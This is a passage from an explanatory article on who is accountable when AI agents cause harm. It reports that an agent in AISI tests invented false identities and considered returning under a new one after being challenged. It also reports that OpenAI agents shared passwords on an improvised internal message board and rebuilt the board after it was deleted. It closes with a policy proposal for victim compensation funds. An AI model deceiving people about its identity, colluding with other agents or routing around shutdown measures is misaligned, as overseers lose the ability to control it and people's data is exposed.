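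Closing one account may not be enough to stop an agent. During the AISI tests, the agent that invented false identities considered coming back under a new identity after someone challenged it. Scientific American describes a separate incident in which OpenAI found that its agents had turned an internal software system into a message board for sharing passwords and assignments. The company rebuilt the system, cancelled the passwords and deleted the board, but the agents then made another board by a different method. OpenAI could in principle switch these agents off because they were running on computers it controlled, but a developer can't switch off a downloaded model running on someone else's machine.

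*The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) separates policies that assign blame from those that bring victims quick relief. If nobody can find the person responsible for an agent, only the second kind, such as a compensation fund, would repay the employer or the customers whose data the agent leaked. AI developers are the most obvious candidates to pay into such a fund.
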